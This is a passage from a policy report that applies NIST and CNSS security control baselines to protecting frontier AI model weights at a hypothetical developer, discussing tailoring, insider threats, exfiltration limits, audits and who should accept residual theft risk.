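A more serious limitation is in the assumptions behind the baselines. NIST assumes, among other things, that systems are networked and general-purpose, that they have several users, and that the organization has the resources to implement the controls. It also lists conditions that the baselines do not address, including insider threats and advanced persistent threats. An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded attacker, typically a foreign intelligence service, that gains access and keeps it for a long time.

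NIST says additional controls are likely needed where either condition applies, and both are realistic for a frontier developer. The high baseline therefore can't be treated as a defense against the attackers in RAND's levels 4 and 5, even if Larkfield puts all 370 entries in place. For example, the catalog includes a control titled "Prevent Exfiltration", but none of the three baselines include it.

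A private company such as Larkfield would also miss a relevant control, the insider threat program (PM-12), if it copied only the "high" column of the baseline tables. PM-12 belongs to the program management family, which NIST leaves out of the baselines because agencies deploy those controls across the whole organization, whatever the impact level of any system.

### Ten controls that apply only at high

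The following controls are in the high baseline but not in the low or moderate baselines. The requirements come from SP 800-53, but NIST wrote them for computer systems in general, so how they apply to training clusters and inference servers is this report's interpretation.

#### Staff and suppliers

Under AC-6(3), an organization chooses a set of privileged commands, allows people to run them over a network only for compelling operational needs, and records the reasons in the security plan. Administrators have to manage the thousands of machines in a training cluster remotely, so if Larkfield applied the rule to every administrative command, it would have to justify routine work as a compelling need. It would do better to apply the rule to the few commands that matter most for the weights, such as copying a server's memory or changing who can read the checkpoint storage.

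PS-4(2) requires the organization to use an automated mechanism either to notify certain staff when someone leaves or to disable that person's access. Suppose Larkfield dismisses an engineer at 10 a.m. and a colleague closes the account by hand at 5 p.m. At one gigabit per second, copying a terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours, so the engineer has time to do it three times. Either option satisfies the control, but automatic disabling closes that gap and a notification alone might not.

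This is the only personnel security entry that the high baseline adds. PS-3, the control for screening an organization's own staff, is the same at all three levels, so moving from moderate to high doesn't require stricter screening. A company can still screen people in sensitive jobs more strictly, because another control requires it to rate the risk of each position.

SA-21 does add screening, but NIST aims it at outside suppliers. The control requires a computer system's developer, meaning whoever builds it, to have appropriate access authorizations and to meet any further screening criteria the organization sets. For Larkfield, these suppliers might be the contractors who write its cluster management software or the firm that maintains its inference servers. The control is still useful, because such people can have as much access to the weights as an employee.

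#### Networks and machines

Security function isolation, SC-3, requires an organization to keep security functions separate from the rest of the system. On a training cluster, these would include the software that decides who can read the weights, the service that hands out encryption keys, and the logs. Researchers run experimental code on the same machines, often with extensive privileges to make the chips run fast. If that code can switch off logging or request any key, the isolation has failed. Larkfield could run the security functions on separate machines, or beneath the layer researchers can reach. This could be among the most expensive of the ten controls, because it affects how the cluster is built.

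SC-7(21) requires an organization to choose system components and isolate them with boundary protections. Larkfield could isolate its checkpoint storage, training machines and inference servers from one another, so that an intruder who takes over one group can't freely reach the others. But it could also meet the wording by isolating a single minor component, so much of the control's value depends on which components the organization chooses.

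An intruder could hide the theft of model weights by encrypting them before sending them out, since the traffic would look much like any other. AC-4(4) requires an organization to prevent encrypted information from bypassing its checks on data flows, for example by decrypting it, blocking it or ending the session. Inference servers exchange encrypted traffic with customers all day, so Larkfield would probably decrypt it at a gateway, inspect it and encrypt it again. The gateway would then become a place where someone could read customers' prompts.

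#### Buildings

PE-3(1) requires an organization to control physical access to the system as well as to the building. This matters most when a developer rents space in a data center, where one guarded entrance may serve many tenants and a technician who passes it could be there to fix another company's equipment. Larkfield would need a locked cage or room around its own machines, with its own access list. Its inference servers are probably in several data centers, each with the weights in memory, so it would need a cage or room like this at each one.

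#### Design and testing

SA-17 requires the developer of a system to produce a design specification and a security architecture. These must describe the security functions completely, show which physical and logical parts perform them, and explain how the parts work together. NIST directs this control mainly at outside suppliers but says that organizations can apply it to in-house work. Larkfield should do so because it designs much of its own software. Both should trace every path to the weights, including the one through the production source code.

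Only the high baseline requires penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Under CA-8, the organization chooses how often to test and which systems or components to test, and an enhancement requires an independent team. For weights, a useful test would give the team an ordinary researcher's account and ask it to get a checkpoint out of the weights system. A test of the customer website would be cheaper but much less informative. If Larkfield tests once a year and releases a model every four months, two out of three models would be released and replaced without a test.

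#### Recovery

The tenth control, CP-10(4), requires an organization to be able to restore components within a set time from protected information that represents a known, working state. Larkfield would need to keep trusted copies of its inference servers' software and weights and be able to reinstall both. A server that restarts from unverified files would recover quickly but might load a tampered model. NIST classifies this control as supporting only availability, but protecting the stored copies also helps integrity.

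### The cost of one overall level

Larkfield rated the availability of its weights system moderate, but the system's overall level is high, so the baseline includes the 15 additions that support only availability. CP-7(4), for example, requires an alternate processing site that is ready to take over. The moderate baseline already requires an alternate site, but keeping one ready is much more demanding for a large model, because the site needs enough specialized chips to run it, and those chips would earn little while idle.

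Some of these controls also work against the security objective that led to the high rating. CP-9(5) requires an organization to regularly transfer backups to an alternate storage site, and a ready alternate processing site would probably need its own copy of the weights. A company that rated its weights high mainly because it feared theft could therefore end up with more copies exposed to theft.

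If a control supports only one or two security objectives, NIST lets an organization downgrade it to match the levels those objectives had before the high water mark was applied. If the lower baseline has no such control, the organization may drop it. A risk assessment has to support the change, and the change must not weaken the protection of security-relevant information.

All 15 additions are therefore candidates for removal at Larkfield, and removing them would leave 355 entries. For an agency that could manage without its copy of a model for a few days, the category might be high for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability. Another 20 availability controls from the moderate baseline would then become candidates, bringing the total to 35, almost a tenth of the high baseline.

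The 15 controls are only candidates for removal, and Larkfield shouldn't drop them all. CP-10(4) has the clearest case for being kept, because integrity is rated high and the control requires the company to restore from protected copies. Even so, the rule removes much of the objection to a single overall level. The remaining objections are mainly that Larkfield must justify each removal, and that a cautious security officer may keep every control because keeping them needs no explanation.

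### The method for national security systems

The government uses a different method for military, intelligence and similar systems. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets it out in CNSSI 1253, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022). The instruction adopts FIPS 199, so raters still give each objective a low, moderate or high level. It does not adopt the overall level from FIPS 200, so a system keeps its three separate levels, such as H-H-M, through the selection of controls.

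The tables in CNSSI 1253 have nine columns, one for each level of each objective. The controls for Larkfield's category are those marked in at least one of the columns for high confidentiality, high integrity and moderate availability. CNSS says that keeping the levels separate makes the selection more specific and reduces later tailoring.

Run through both methods, the same category gives different starting points:

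| | FIPS 200 and SP 800-53B | CNSSI 1253 |
|---|---|---|
| Level used to select controls | High | High, high, moderate |
| The 15 additions that support only availability | Included until the organization removes them | Not selected, unless CNSS added them at moderate availability |
| Insiders and advanced persistent threats | Left to tailoring | Minimum protection included |
| Time limits and other values inside controls | Mostly for the organization to choose | CNSS sets minimum values for many |

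The second row follows from the method, though CNSS moves some controls to lower levels. For example, NIST assigns limits on simultaneous logins (AC-10) only to high-impact systems, while CNSS also selects them when availability is moderate, citing insiders and advanced attackers.

CNSSI 1253 requires fewer availability controls, but it isn't an easier standard. It assumes that insider threats exist and that advanced attackers are targeting the systems and may already be inside them. In the access control family alone, it has at least 12 entries for an H-H-M system that NIST's high baseline lacks. These include restrictions on shared accounts, limits on the privileges with which code runs, and the ability to cut off remote access. It also applies some of NIST's high-only controls much more widely. For example, NIST requires account monitoring for unusual activity, AC-2(12), only for high-impact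 systems, but CNSS requires it even where confidentiality and integrity are low.

CNSS calls its additions the minimal protection against these threats, so they aren't a complete defense either. For weights, though, CNSS's assumptions are more accurate than NIST's.

Another advantage of borrowing the values CNSS sets for controls is that a developer that assesses itself would have fewer values to choose. For example, AC-2(13) requires an organization to disable the accounts of high-risk individuals within a set time of discovering the risk. NIST leaves the time blank, so Larkfield could write in a week, whereas CNSS sets 30 minutes.

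Some of the values are a poor fit for an AI cluster. CNSS limits every account to three simultaneous sessions, but an automated training job may need connections to thousands of machines at once. Larkfield could reasonably keep that limit for people's accounts and set a different one for the accounts that run jobs.

Larkfield is not required to follow CNSSI 1253. The instruction could still matter to developers with Pentagon agreements, because Section 1513 sets a similar standard for the strictest tier of the Pentagon's AI security framework. If the Pentagon takes its controls from CNSSI 1253, a rating of {high, high, moderate} would lead to a noticeably different set of controls than a civilian agency would use.

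### What a claim to meet the baseline covers

A baseline applies to one system. If Larkfield announces that it "meets the NIST high baseline", the claim, like a FedRAMP certification, might cover the inference servers and leave out the research cluster, which holds the same weights. The claim could be accurate, but a customer or legislator could learn very little from it.

A reader would also need to know which controls Larkfield removed and why. NIST requires organizations to account for every control in the baseline and record the reason for each removal, so this record should exist. Larkfield might not publish it, partly because a list of missing controls would help an attacker, but it could show the list to a customer or an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement.

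Both the moderate and the high baseline require independent assessors, but under SP 800-53 these can come from another part of the same organization. An assessment by Larkfield's internal audit team could satisfy the control, though it would be weaker evidence than one by a firm with no stake in the next model release.

Even a thorough assessment can mislead if it only counts passes and failures. NIST suggests that organizations group controls that serve a common purpose into capabilities and judge whether each group achieves its purpose. The failure of one control may not matter if others make up for it, but a single failure can also be serious. Larkfield could pass 369 entries and fail only PS-4(2), and the dismissed engineer would still have access to the weights for seven hours.

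For weights, the most useful capability to define might be "no single person can remove a usable copy of the model". It would combine limits on privileged commands, isolation of checkpoint storage, checks on encrypted traffic and automatic closing of accounts. An outside team could test it by trying to remove a copy, and Larkfield could report the result without publishing its list of controls.

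## Tailoring the baseline to model weights

The high baseline is a general list, so Larkfield has to fit it to a system that holds frontier weights, which NIST calls tailoring. An organization can add or remove controls, and it can consider cost, schedule and performance when it decides, but each decision needs a sound reason based on the organization's work and the risk. An agency can't remove a control that meets a requirement of federal law or policy.

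### The steps in order

Larkfield starts with common controls, which one part of an organization provides and several systems share. Its human resources department already screens every new employee, so the weights system can use that screening. NIST has the system owner and the authorizing official decide whether a shared control protects a system well enough. A background check designed for someone who books travel is probably not thorough enough for someone who can copy a checkpoint. Larkfield could keep the company-wide check and add a more thorough one for employees with that access, which would make screening a hybrid control.

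The next step is scoping, which means leaving out controls that don't apply. A control on a specific technology applies only if the system uses that technology. If Larkfield's training cluster has no wireless network, Larkfield can drop AC-18(5), a control on antennas and transmission power that appears only in the high baseline. It should keep AC-18(3), which requires an organization to disable wireless equipment it doesn't intend to use, because servers can arrive with wireless chips that the buyer didn't request.

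Another NIST scoping rule, which is easier to abuse, is that a control may be inappropriate if it would interfere with the organization's mission. Most security measures slow researchers down a little, so a developer whose mission is to train models quickly could use this rule against much of the baseline. Larkfield could limit the rule to controls that would stop necessary work rather than just slow it.

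If a necessary control is impractical, the organization can choose a compensating control that gives comparable protection. Suppose Larkfield learns of a serious software flaw in the middle of a 100-day training run that costs $5 million a day. Stopping the cluster for half a day to install the fix would cost about $2.5 million. Larkfield could instead cut the affected machines off from other networks and review their logs every few hours until the next planned stop. NIST wants the organization to look for a compensating control in the SP 800-53 catalog first, explain why it couldn't use the original control, and accept the remaining risk. Larkfield should also set an end date, because a temporary arrangement can easily last for the rest of the run.

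Many controls have blanks for the organization to fill in, which NIST calls parameters. For penetration testing (CA-8), Larkfield could fill in "before each model release" instead of "once a year". Once the organization chooses a value, that value becomes a permanent part of the control. NIST also suggests that organizations that work together agree on shared values. If several frontier developers did this, each would find it harder to justify a much more lenient value.

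The organization then adds controls to the baseline to counter specific threats. For model weights, this is the most important step, because NIST's baselines do not address insiders or advanced persistent threats.

The last activity on NIST's list is to add detail so that engineers know what a control means in practice. A rule that limits access to "model weights" might leave an engineer unsure whether it covers a compressed copy. Larkfield's version should name compressed copies, late checkpoints, files that store changes to another model, and snapshots of a server's memory. NIST warns organizations not to change a control's intent when adding detail.

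Larkfield has to document all of this in its security plan, including the reason for removing each control, and responsible officials have to approve it. An entry for the wireless control might read: "AC-18(5), removed. The cluster has no wireless equipment. Staff check for it every three months under AC-18(3)." A reviewer could test that entry by walking through the building with a radio scanner.

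### Lowering the availability controls

Because Larkfield rated availability moderate, it can consider removing the 15 high-only controls that support only availability. It can't lower a control that also protects confidentiality or integrity, both of which it rated high. A risk assessment has to support each change, and keys, access lists and other security-relevant information must stay as well protected as before. The decision varies by control because of these limits and some practical considerations.

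| Decision | Controls | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | CP-9(3), separate storage for critical backups | The backups can include security software and access settings |
| Keep | CP-9(2), restoring a sample of the backups as a test | An unreadable archive could go unnoticed for years |
| Keep | CP-10(4), restoring from protected copies | It also helps undo tampering |
| Keep as common controls | PE-11(1), PE-13(2) and PE-15(1), on backup power, fire and water | The data center probably provides them for every tenant |
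| Modify | CP-9(5), regular transfers of backups to another site | One encrypted copy of each finished model is enough |
| Remove | CP-2(2), CP-2(5), CP-3(1), CP-4(2), CP-6(2), CP-7(4), CP-8(3) and CP-8(4) | They mainly make recovery faster, and Larkfield can tolerate a short outage |

Larkfield therefore removes eight of the baseline's 370 controls, leaving 362 before any other tailoring. Removing CP-7(4) probably helps most, because Larkfield no longer has to keep its alternate processing site ready and can keep weights off that site until they are needed there.

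These decisions depend on how customers use the model. If a hospital starts to rely on it for emergencies, the availability rating becomes high and the reason for removing the eight controls no longer applies. The security plan should state this condition next to each removed control. Otherwise the sales team could sign a contract with the hospital without anyone reconsidering the decision about the backup site.

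### Controls to add for weights

None of the following controls are in NIST's three baselines. The last column shows how each one applies to model weights, which NIST does not discuss in these controls.

| Control | What it requires | What it would add for weights |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two people must approve chosen commands or actions | One administrator couldn't copy a checkpoint alone |
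| CM-5(4), dual authorization for changes | Two people must approve chosen changes to the system | One engineer couldn't add code that sends the weights elsewhere |
| AU-9(5), dual authorization for logs | Two people must approve moving or deleting chosen logs | A thief would find it harder to hide a copy afterwards |
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | The organization must stop data from leaving without permission and test whether it can | It would limit how fast weights could leave and show whether the limit works |
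| SC-31, covert channel analysis | The organization must look for hidden ways to send data and estimate their capacity | It would show how long a thief would need to smuggle out a model |
| RA-10, threat hunting | Staff must search for intruders that existing controls have missed | It could find a spy who already has a valid account |
| CA-8(2), red-team exercises | Testers must imitate a real adversary | It would test the whole route to the weights, including the staff |
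| AU-13, monitoring for disclosure | The organization must search outside sources for leaked information | It might reveal a theft that left no trace inside |

#### Two-person approval

The main benefit of dual authorization is protection against insiders. Suppose 50 administrators can each copy the weights alone, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance a year of deciding to steal them. The chance that at least one will is:

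1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

If a theft needs two dishonest administrators, the chance of having at least two in the same year is about 0.12 percent, and they would also have to find each other. This fortyfold reduction assumes that the second person always checks the request. If honest colleagues approve one request in five without reading it, the chance that a lone thief succeeds with a single request is about 1 percent a year, and it is higher if the thief can keep asking.

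Larkfield could reduce this problem by using dual authorization only for rare actions, so that a request to copy a checkpoint looks unusual. Training software saves checkpoints all day, and two people asked to approve each one would quickly get used to clicking "yes". The company also has to protect the approval software, because a second approval adds very little protection if one administrator can edit the list of approvers.

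#### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are large, which gives the defender an advantage that a short password doesn't offer. The time a thief needs is simply the size of the files divided by the speed at which data can leave:

| Outgoing speed available to the thief | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months |
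| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

Compressing the weights to half a byte each halves these times. Limiting the transfer rate out of checkpoint storage gives the security team time to notice a theft, but only if someone watches for slow, steady transfers as well as fast ones.

Tenable's *Prevent Unauthorized Exfiltration*, which reproduces an older version of NIST's wording, lists several ways to do this. The organization can close outside connections it doesn't need and watch for unusual volumes or kinds of traffic. It can also look for beaconing, in which planted software regularly contacts its controller, and for steganography, which hides data inside ordinary-looking content.

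Steganography is a difficult problem for inference servers because they have to send answers to customers. Suppose Larkfield's servers send 500 gigabytes of answers a day and an intruder can hide stolen data in 1 percent of that. Stealing a full copy of the weights would take 200 days, and a half-size copy would take 100. If Larkfield replaces its model every four months, the intruder would have the smaller copy about three weeks before the replacement. Controlling the answers undetected for that long would be hard, but a foreign intelligence service might be patient enough to try. Covert channel analysis should produce estimates like this. If the capacity turned out to be a thousand times smaller, Larkfield could reasonably spend its money elsewhere.

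#### Searching for intruders

Threat hunting and red-team exercises depend heavily on the people who do them. A company could satisfy the wording of these controls with two junior analysts and a yearly exercise. Larkfield can make both more useful by setting specific tasks in advance, such as finding every account that read more than a tenth of a checkpoint in the past month. It should also give the hunters access to the research clusters as well as the customer-facing servers.

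If Larkfield could make only three additions to the baseline, dual authorization, exfiltration prevention and threat hunting would be a sensible choice. Dual authorization guards against a dishonest employee, exfiltration prevention suits files as large as model weights, and threat hunting helps find an intruder who is already inside.

### NIST's requirements against advanced attackers

NIST has already selected a set of measures against advanced persistent threats in SP 800-172, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026). The current version, released on May 13, 2026, supplements SP 800-171, which underlies most contractors' duties to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI). SP 800-172 covers CUI that belongs to a critical program or a high value asset.

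In the public draft of the revision, Ross and Pillitteri (2025) described such an attacker as one that combines cyber, physical and deceptive methods, adapts to the defenders, and may establish itself in a system now to act later.

The revision is substantial. According to *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, NIST added 80 controls, withdrew 12 and significantly changed another 12. NIST says it expanded the requirements on access, network segmentation, asset management and supply chains, and the law firm adds threat detection to the list. These areas could help protect weights in the following ways:

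| Area | Possible use for weights |
|---|---|
| Access | Let staff and programs read checkpoints only for a stated task |
| Network segmentation | Keep finished models away from the machines that run experiments |
| Asset management | List every server and archive that holds a copy, including old checkpoints |
| Supply chain | Check the companies whose hardware and updates run beside the weights |
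| Threat detection | Look for a legitimate account that behaves strangely |

The requirements in SP 800-172 would overlap with what Larkfield has already added, because NIST kept them consistent with their source controls in SP 800-53. For example, the 2021 edition, since replaced, required two-person approval for critical or sensitive operations that affect CUI, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*. The main advantage of SP 800-172 is that someone other than the developer chose the list. Larkfield would have to explain why it left out an item on that list, but nobody would notice if it never picked the same item from the much longer SP 800-53 catalog.

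The requirements in SP 800-172 apply to a company only if a federal agency selects them and puts them in a contract or other agreement, and Pillitteri and Ross don't expect agencies to select them all. Most frontier weights aren't CUI. An agency that paid Larkfield to train a model on the agency's CUI could impose the requirements, but Larkfield can choose whether to apply them to its own model. Even the Pentagon's strictest certification, CMMC Level 3, uses 24 requirements from the 2021 edition, and the Pentagon plans further rulemaking before it changes them.

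### NIST's overlays for AI systems

A ready-made overlay would save each developer from tailoring the baseline alone. On August 14, 2025, NIST published a concept paper for a series of overlays covering generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*.

On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the project, changing its abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the change followed an executive order of September 29 that directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents use the old name.

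Progress has been slow. NIST originally aimed to take one use case at a time and to publish the first draft overlay for public comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. By the start of December 2026, the only overlay text on the project page was an annotated outline from January about predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, such as those that screen loan applications. NIST (2026) plans to use this material in two reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A.

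The developer overlay matters most for a company like Larkfield. The project page lists model weights, training data and configuration settings among the components the overlays will address. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the developer overlay as a mapping from SP 800-53 controls to SP 800-218A and AI 800-1. SP 800-218A identifies the security-critical parts of a model and good practices for securing them. AI 800-1 is a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. NIST adds "resources pending", so a developer shouldn't wait for the overlay before securing its weights.

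NIST's descriptions of the project don't assign an impact level to any of the five use cases. If NIST built the developer overlay on the moderate baseline, a company with high-impact weights that followed only the overlay would miss the 83 controls that the high baseline adds. Such a company should keep the high baseline and take only the AI-specific additions from the overlay. NIST could avoid the confusion by publishing a separate version for each level, or by stating that the overlay doesn't replace the organization's own rating.

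### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also writing an AI version of its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to the results a security program should achieve. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published as a preliminary draft on December 16, 2025, covers three areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. Protecting the weights belongs in the first area.

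The Cybersecurity Framework has no low, moderate or high baselines, so a FIPS 199 rating doesn't select a particular part of the Profile. A company could use the Profile to check that it hasn't forgotten a whole subject, such as recovery after an attack, and then use SP 800-53 to choose the controls. Following the Profile doesn't show that a company protects its weights at the high level, because the Profile doesn't use the FIPS 199 scale.

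Comments on the draft closed on January 30, 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST still listed the status of the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, as "Reviewing Comments".

### RAND's list for comparison

RAND's 2026 guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, is further along than NIST's developer overlay because it already has specific controls for model weights. Its table for weights has 19 controls in ten groups. The controls include encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, keeping them on secure servers rather than local devices, checking them with cryptographic hashes, and limiting physical access. The guide links each control to known threats, such as model theft, from two public lists.

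Most of these measures have a close equivalent in the moderate baseline, but RAND's wording is more useful to an engineer. "Store weights on secure servers, not local devices" leaves less room for interpretation than a general rule about access to information. For a developer with no security plan for its weights, RAND's table would be a good list of tasks for the first week.

However, the table is too short for Larkfield. It omits two-person approval, limits on outgoing data and threat hunting. It also has no impact levels, so the same 19 controls apply to a spam filter and a frontier model.

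RAND lists regular backups among the protections against model theft, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Larkfield's single encrypted copy of each finished model better suits weights that mainly need secrecy.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some chance of theft will remain however well Larkfield tailors its controls, and its authorizing official, the chief operating officer, has to accept that risk. NIST ties the decision to the organization's risk tolerance.

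Suppose the tailored controls leave a 1 percent chance of theft each year. With the invented figures used earlier, the chief operating officer would be accepting expected losses of $10 million a year for the company and 20 lives a year outside it. Larkfield's risk tolerance is a reasonable guide to whether to accept the financial loss, but it is hard to see why it should decide whether to accept the deaths.

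An agency's authorizing official also accepts risks to strangers without asking them, but the official works for an elected government, and inspectors general and Congress can question the decision. Larkfield's chief operating officer answers to a board whose members may own shares that rise in value if the next model is released on time.

#### Outside auditors

An independent firm could check whether the controls work and whether the reasons for removing some controls are sound. This would catch false claims and careless assessments. Larkfield could afford it, since even a $5 million audit would be 0.05 percent of its yearly revenue. The cost concerns that led the Pentagon to suspend part of CMMC were about much smaller companies.

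The usual objection is that the company chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. Larkfield could also limit the audit to its inference servers and leave out the research clusters. A law or an industry body could largely solve both problems by assigning auditors and requiring them to examine every system that holds the weights.

But an auditor normally judges whether a company meets a standard, not whether the standard is strict enough. If Larkfield's plan accepts a 1 percent yearly chance of theft, the auditor can say whether 1 percent is a fair estimate, but someone else has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. The auditors also need to see the company's weaknesses in detail, so their files become a target for thieves.

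#### A government sign-off

A government official could approve the remaining risk before a developer trains or stores a dangerous model. This would give the decision to someone who is supposed to represent the people at risk. The government may also know more than the developer about which foreign intelligence services are trying to steal models.

There are serious objections to this. The government would have to compete with AI companies to hire staff who understand training clusters. It also buys AI models and wants American companies to stay ahead, so it isn't a neutral judge. An official could use the power to punish a company over an unrelated dispute. The government explained so little about the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models that outsiders couldn't rule this out, though the order doesn't prove it happened. Federal policy in 2026 also opposed licensing AI development.

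Delay, another common objection, is less of a problem than it seems because the federal method authorizes systems rather than individual models. An official could approve the weights system once and review it again only when its category or defenses change significantly. If every model needed its own two-month review and Larkfield released one every four months, it would spend half of each cycle waiting.

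A company might also relax once it has official approval, or argue in court that the government shares the blame for a theft. Congress could state in the law that approval doesn't protect a negligent developer.

#### Liability

Courts could make the developer pay for the harm caused by a theft, which would give it a reason to consider that harm in advance. This needs no new licensing office and leaves the choice of controls to the people who know the system.

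Liability works poorly for the worst cases. At $10 million per life, an attack that killed 100,000 people would do $1 trillion of damage, or 100 years of Larkfield's revenue. The company would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little more reason to prevent an attack of that size than one a hundredth as large. The victims' families would also have to prove that the attacker used Larkfield's stolen model and that the model made a difference. Compulsory insurance could help with smaller harms, and insurers would have their own reasons to inspect Larkfield's security, but no ordinary policy would cover the full loss.

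#### A shared signature

SP 800-53 already provides a way to share the decision. Control enhancement CA-6(2), joint authorization between organizations, requires several authorizing officials, at least one of them from outside the organization. NIST did not include it in any baseline, so Larkfield would have to add it.

Larkfield could ask the outside official for the second signature only when it removes a control that protects the weights from theft, or when it accepts a risk that more than 50 people could die. The official wouldn't have to approve every printer and password rule, which would keep the work manageable and give them a real chance to refuse.

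Finding that person is difficult. A customer's security officer mainly cares about the customer's own data. An academic might have no staff to check the company's claims, and anyone who signs could be sued if the weights are stolen. Larkfield could also end a voluntary arrangement the first time the outsider refuses to sign. A fixed-term contract and a duty to tell the board and the public if the outsider refuses or leaves would make ending it more embarrassing but not impossible.

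A shared signature and an independent audit together are probably the strongest arrangement a developer can set up by itself. The auditor would establish how much risk remains, and the outside official would help decide whether to accept it. Larkfield could still replace that official, and only a law could prevent it from doing so.
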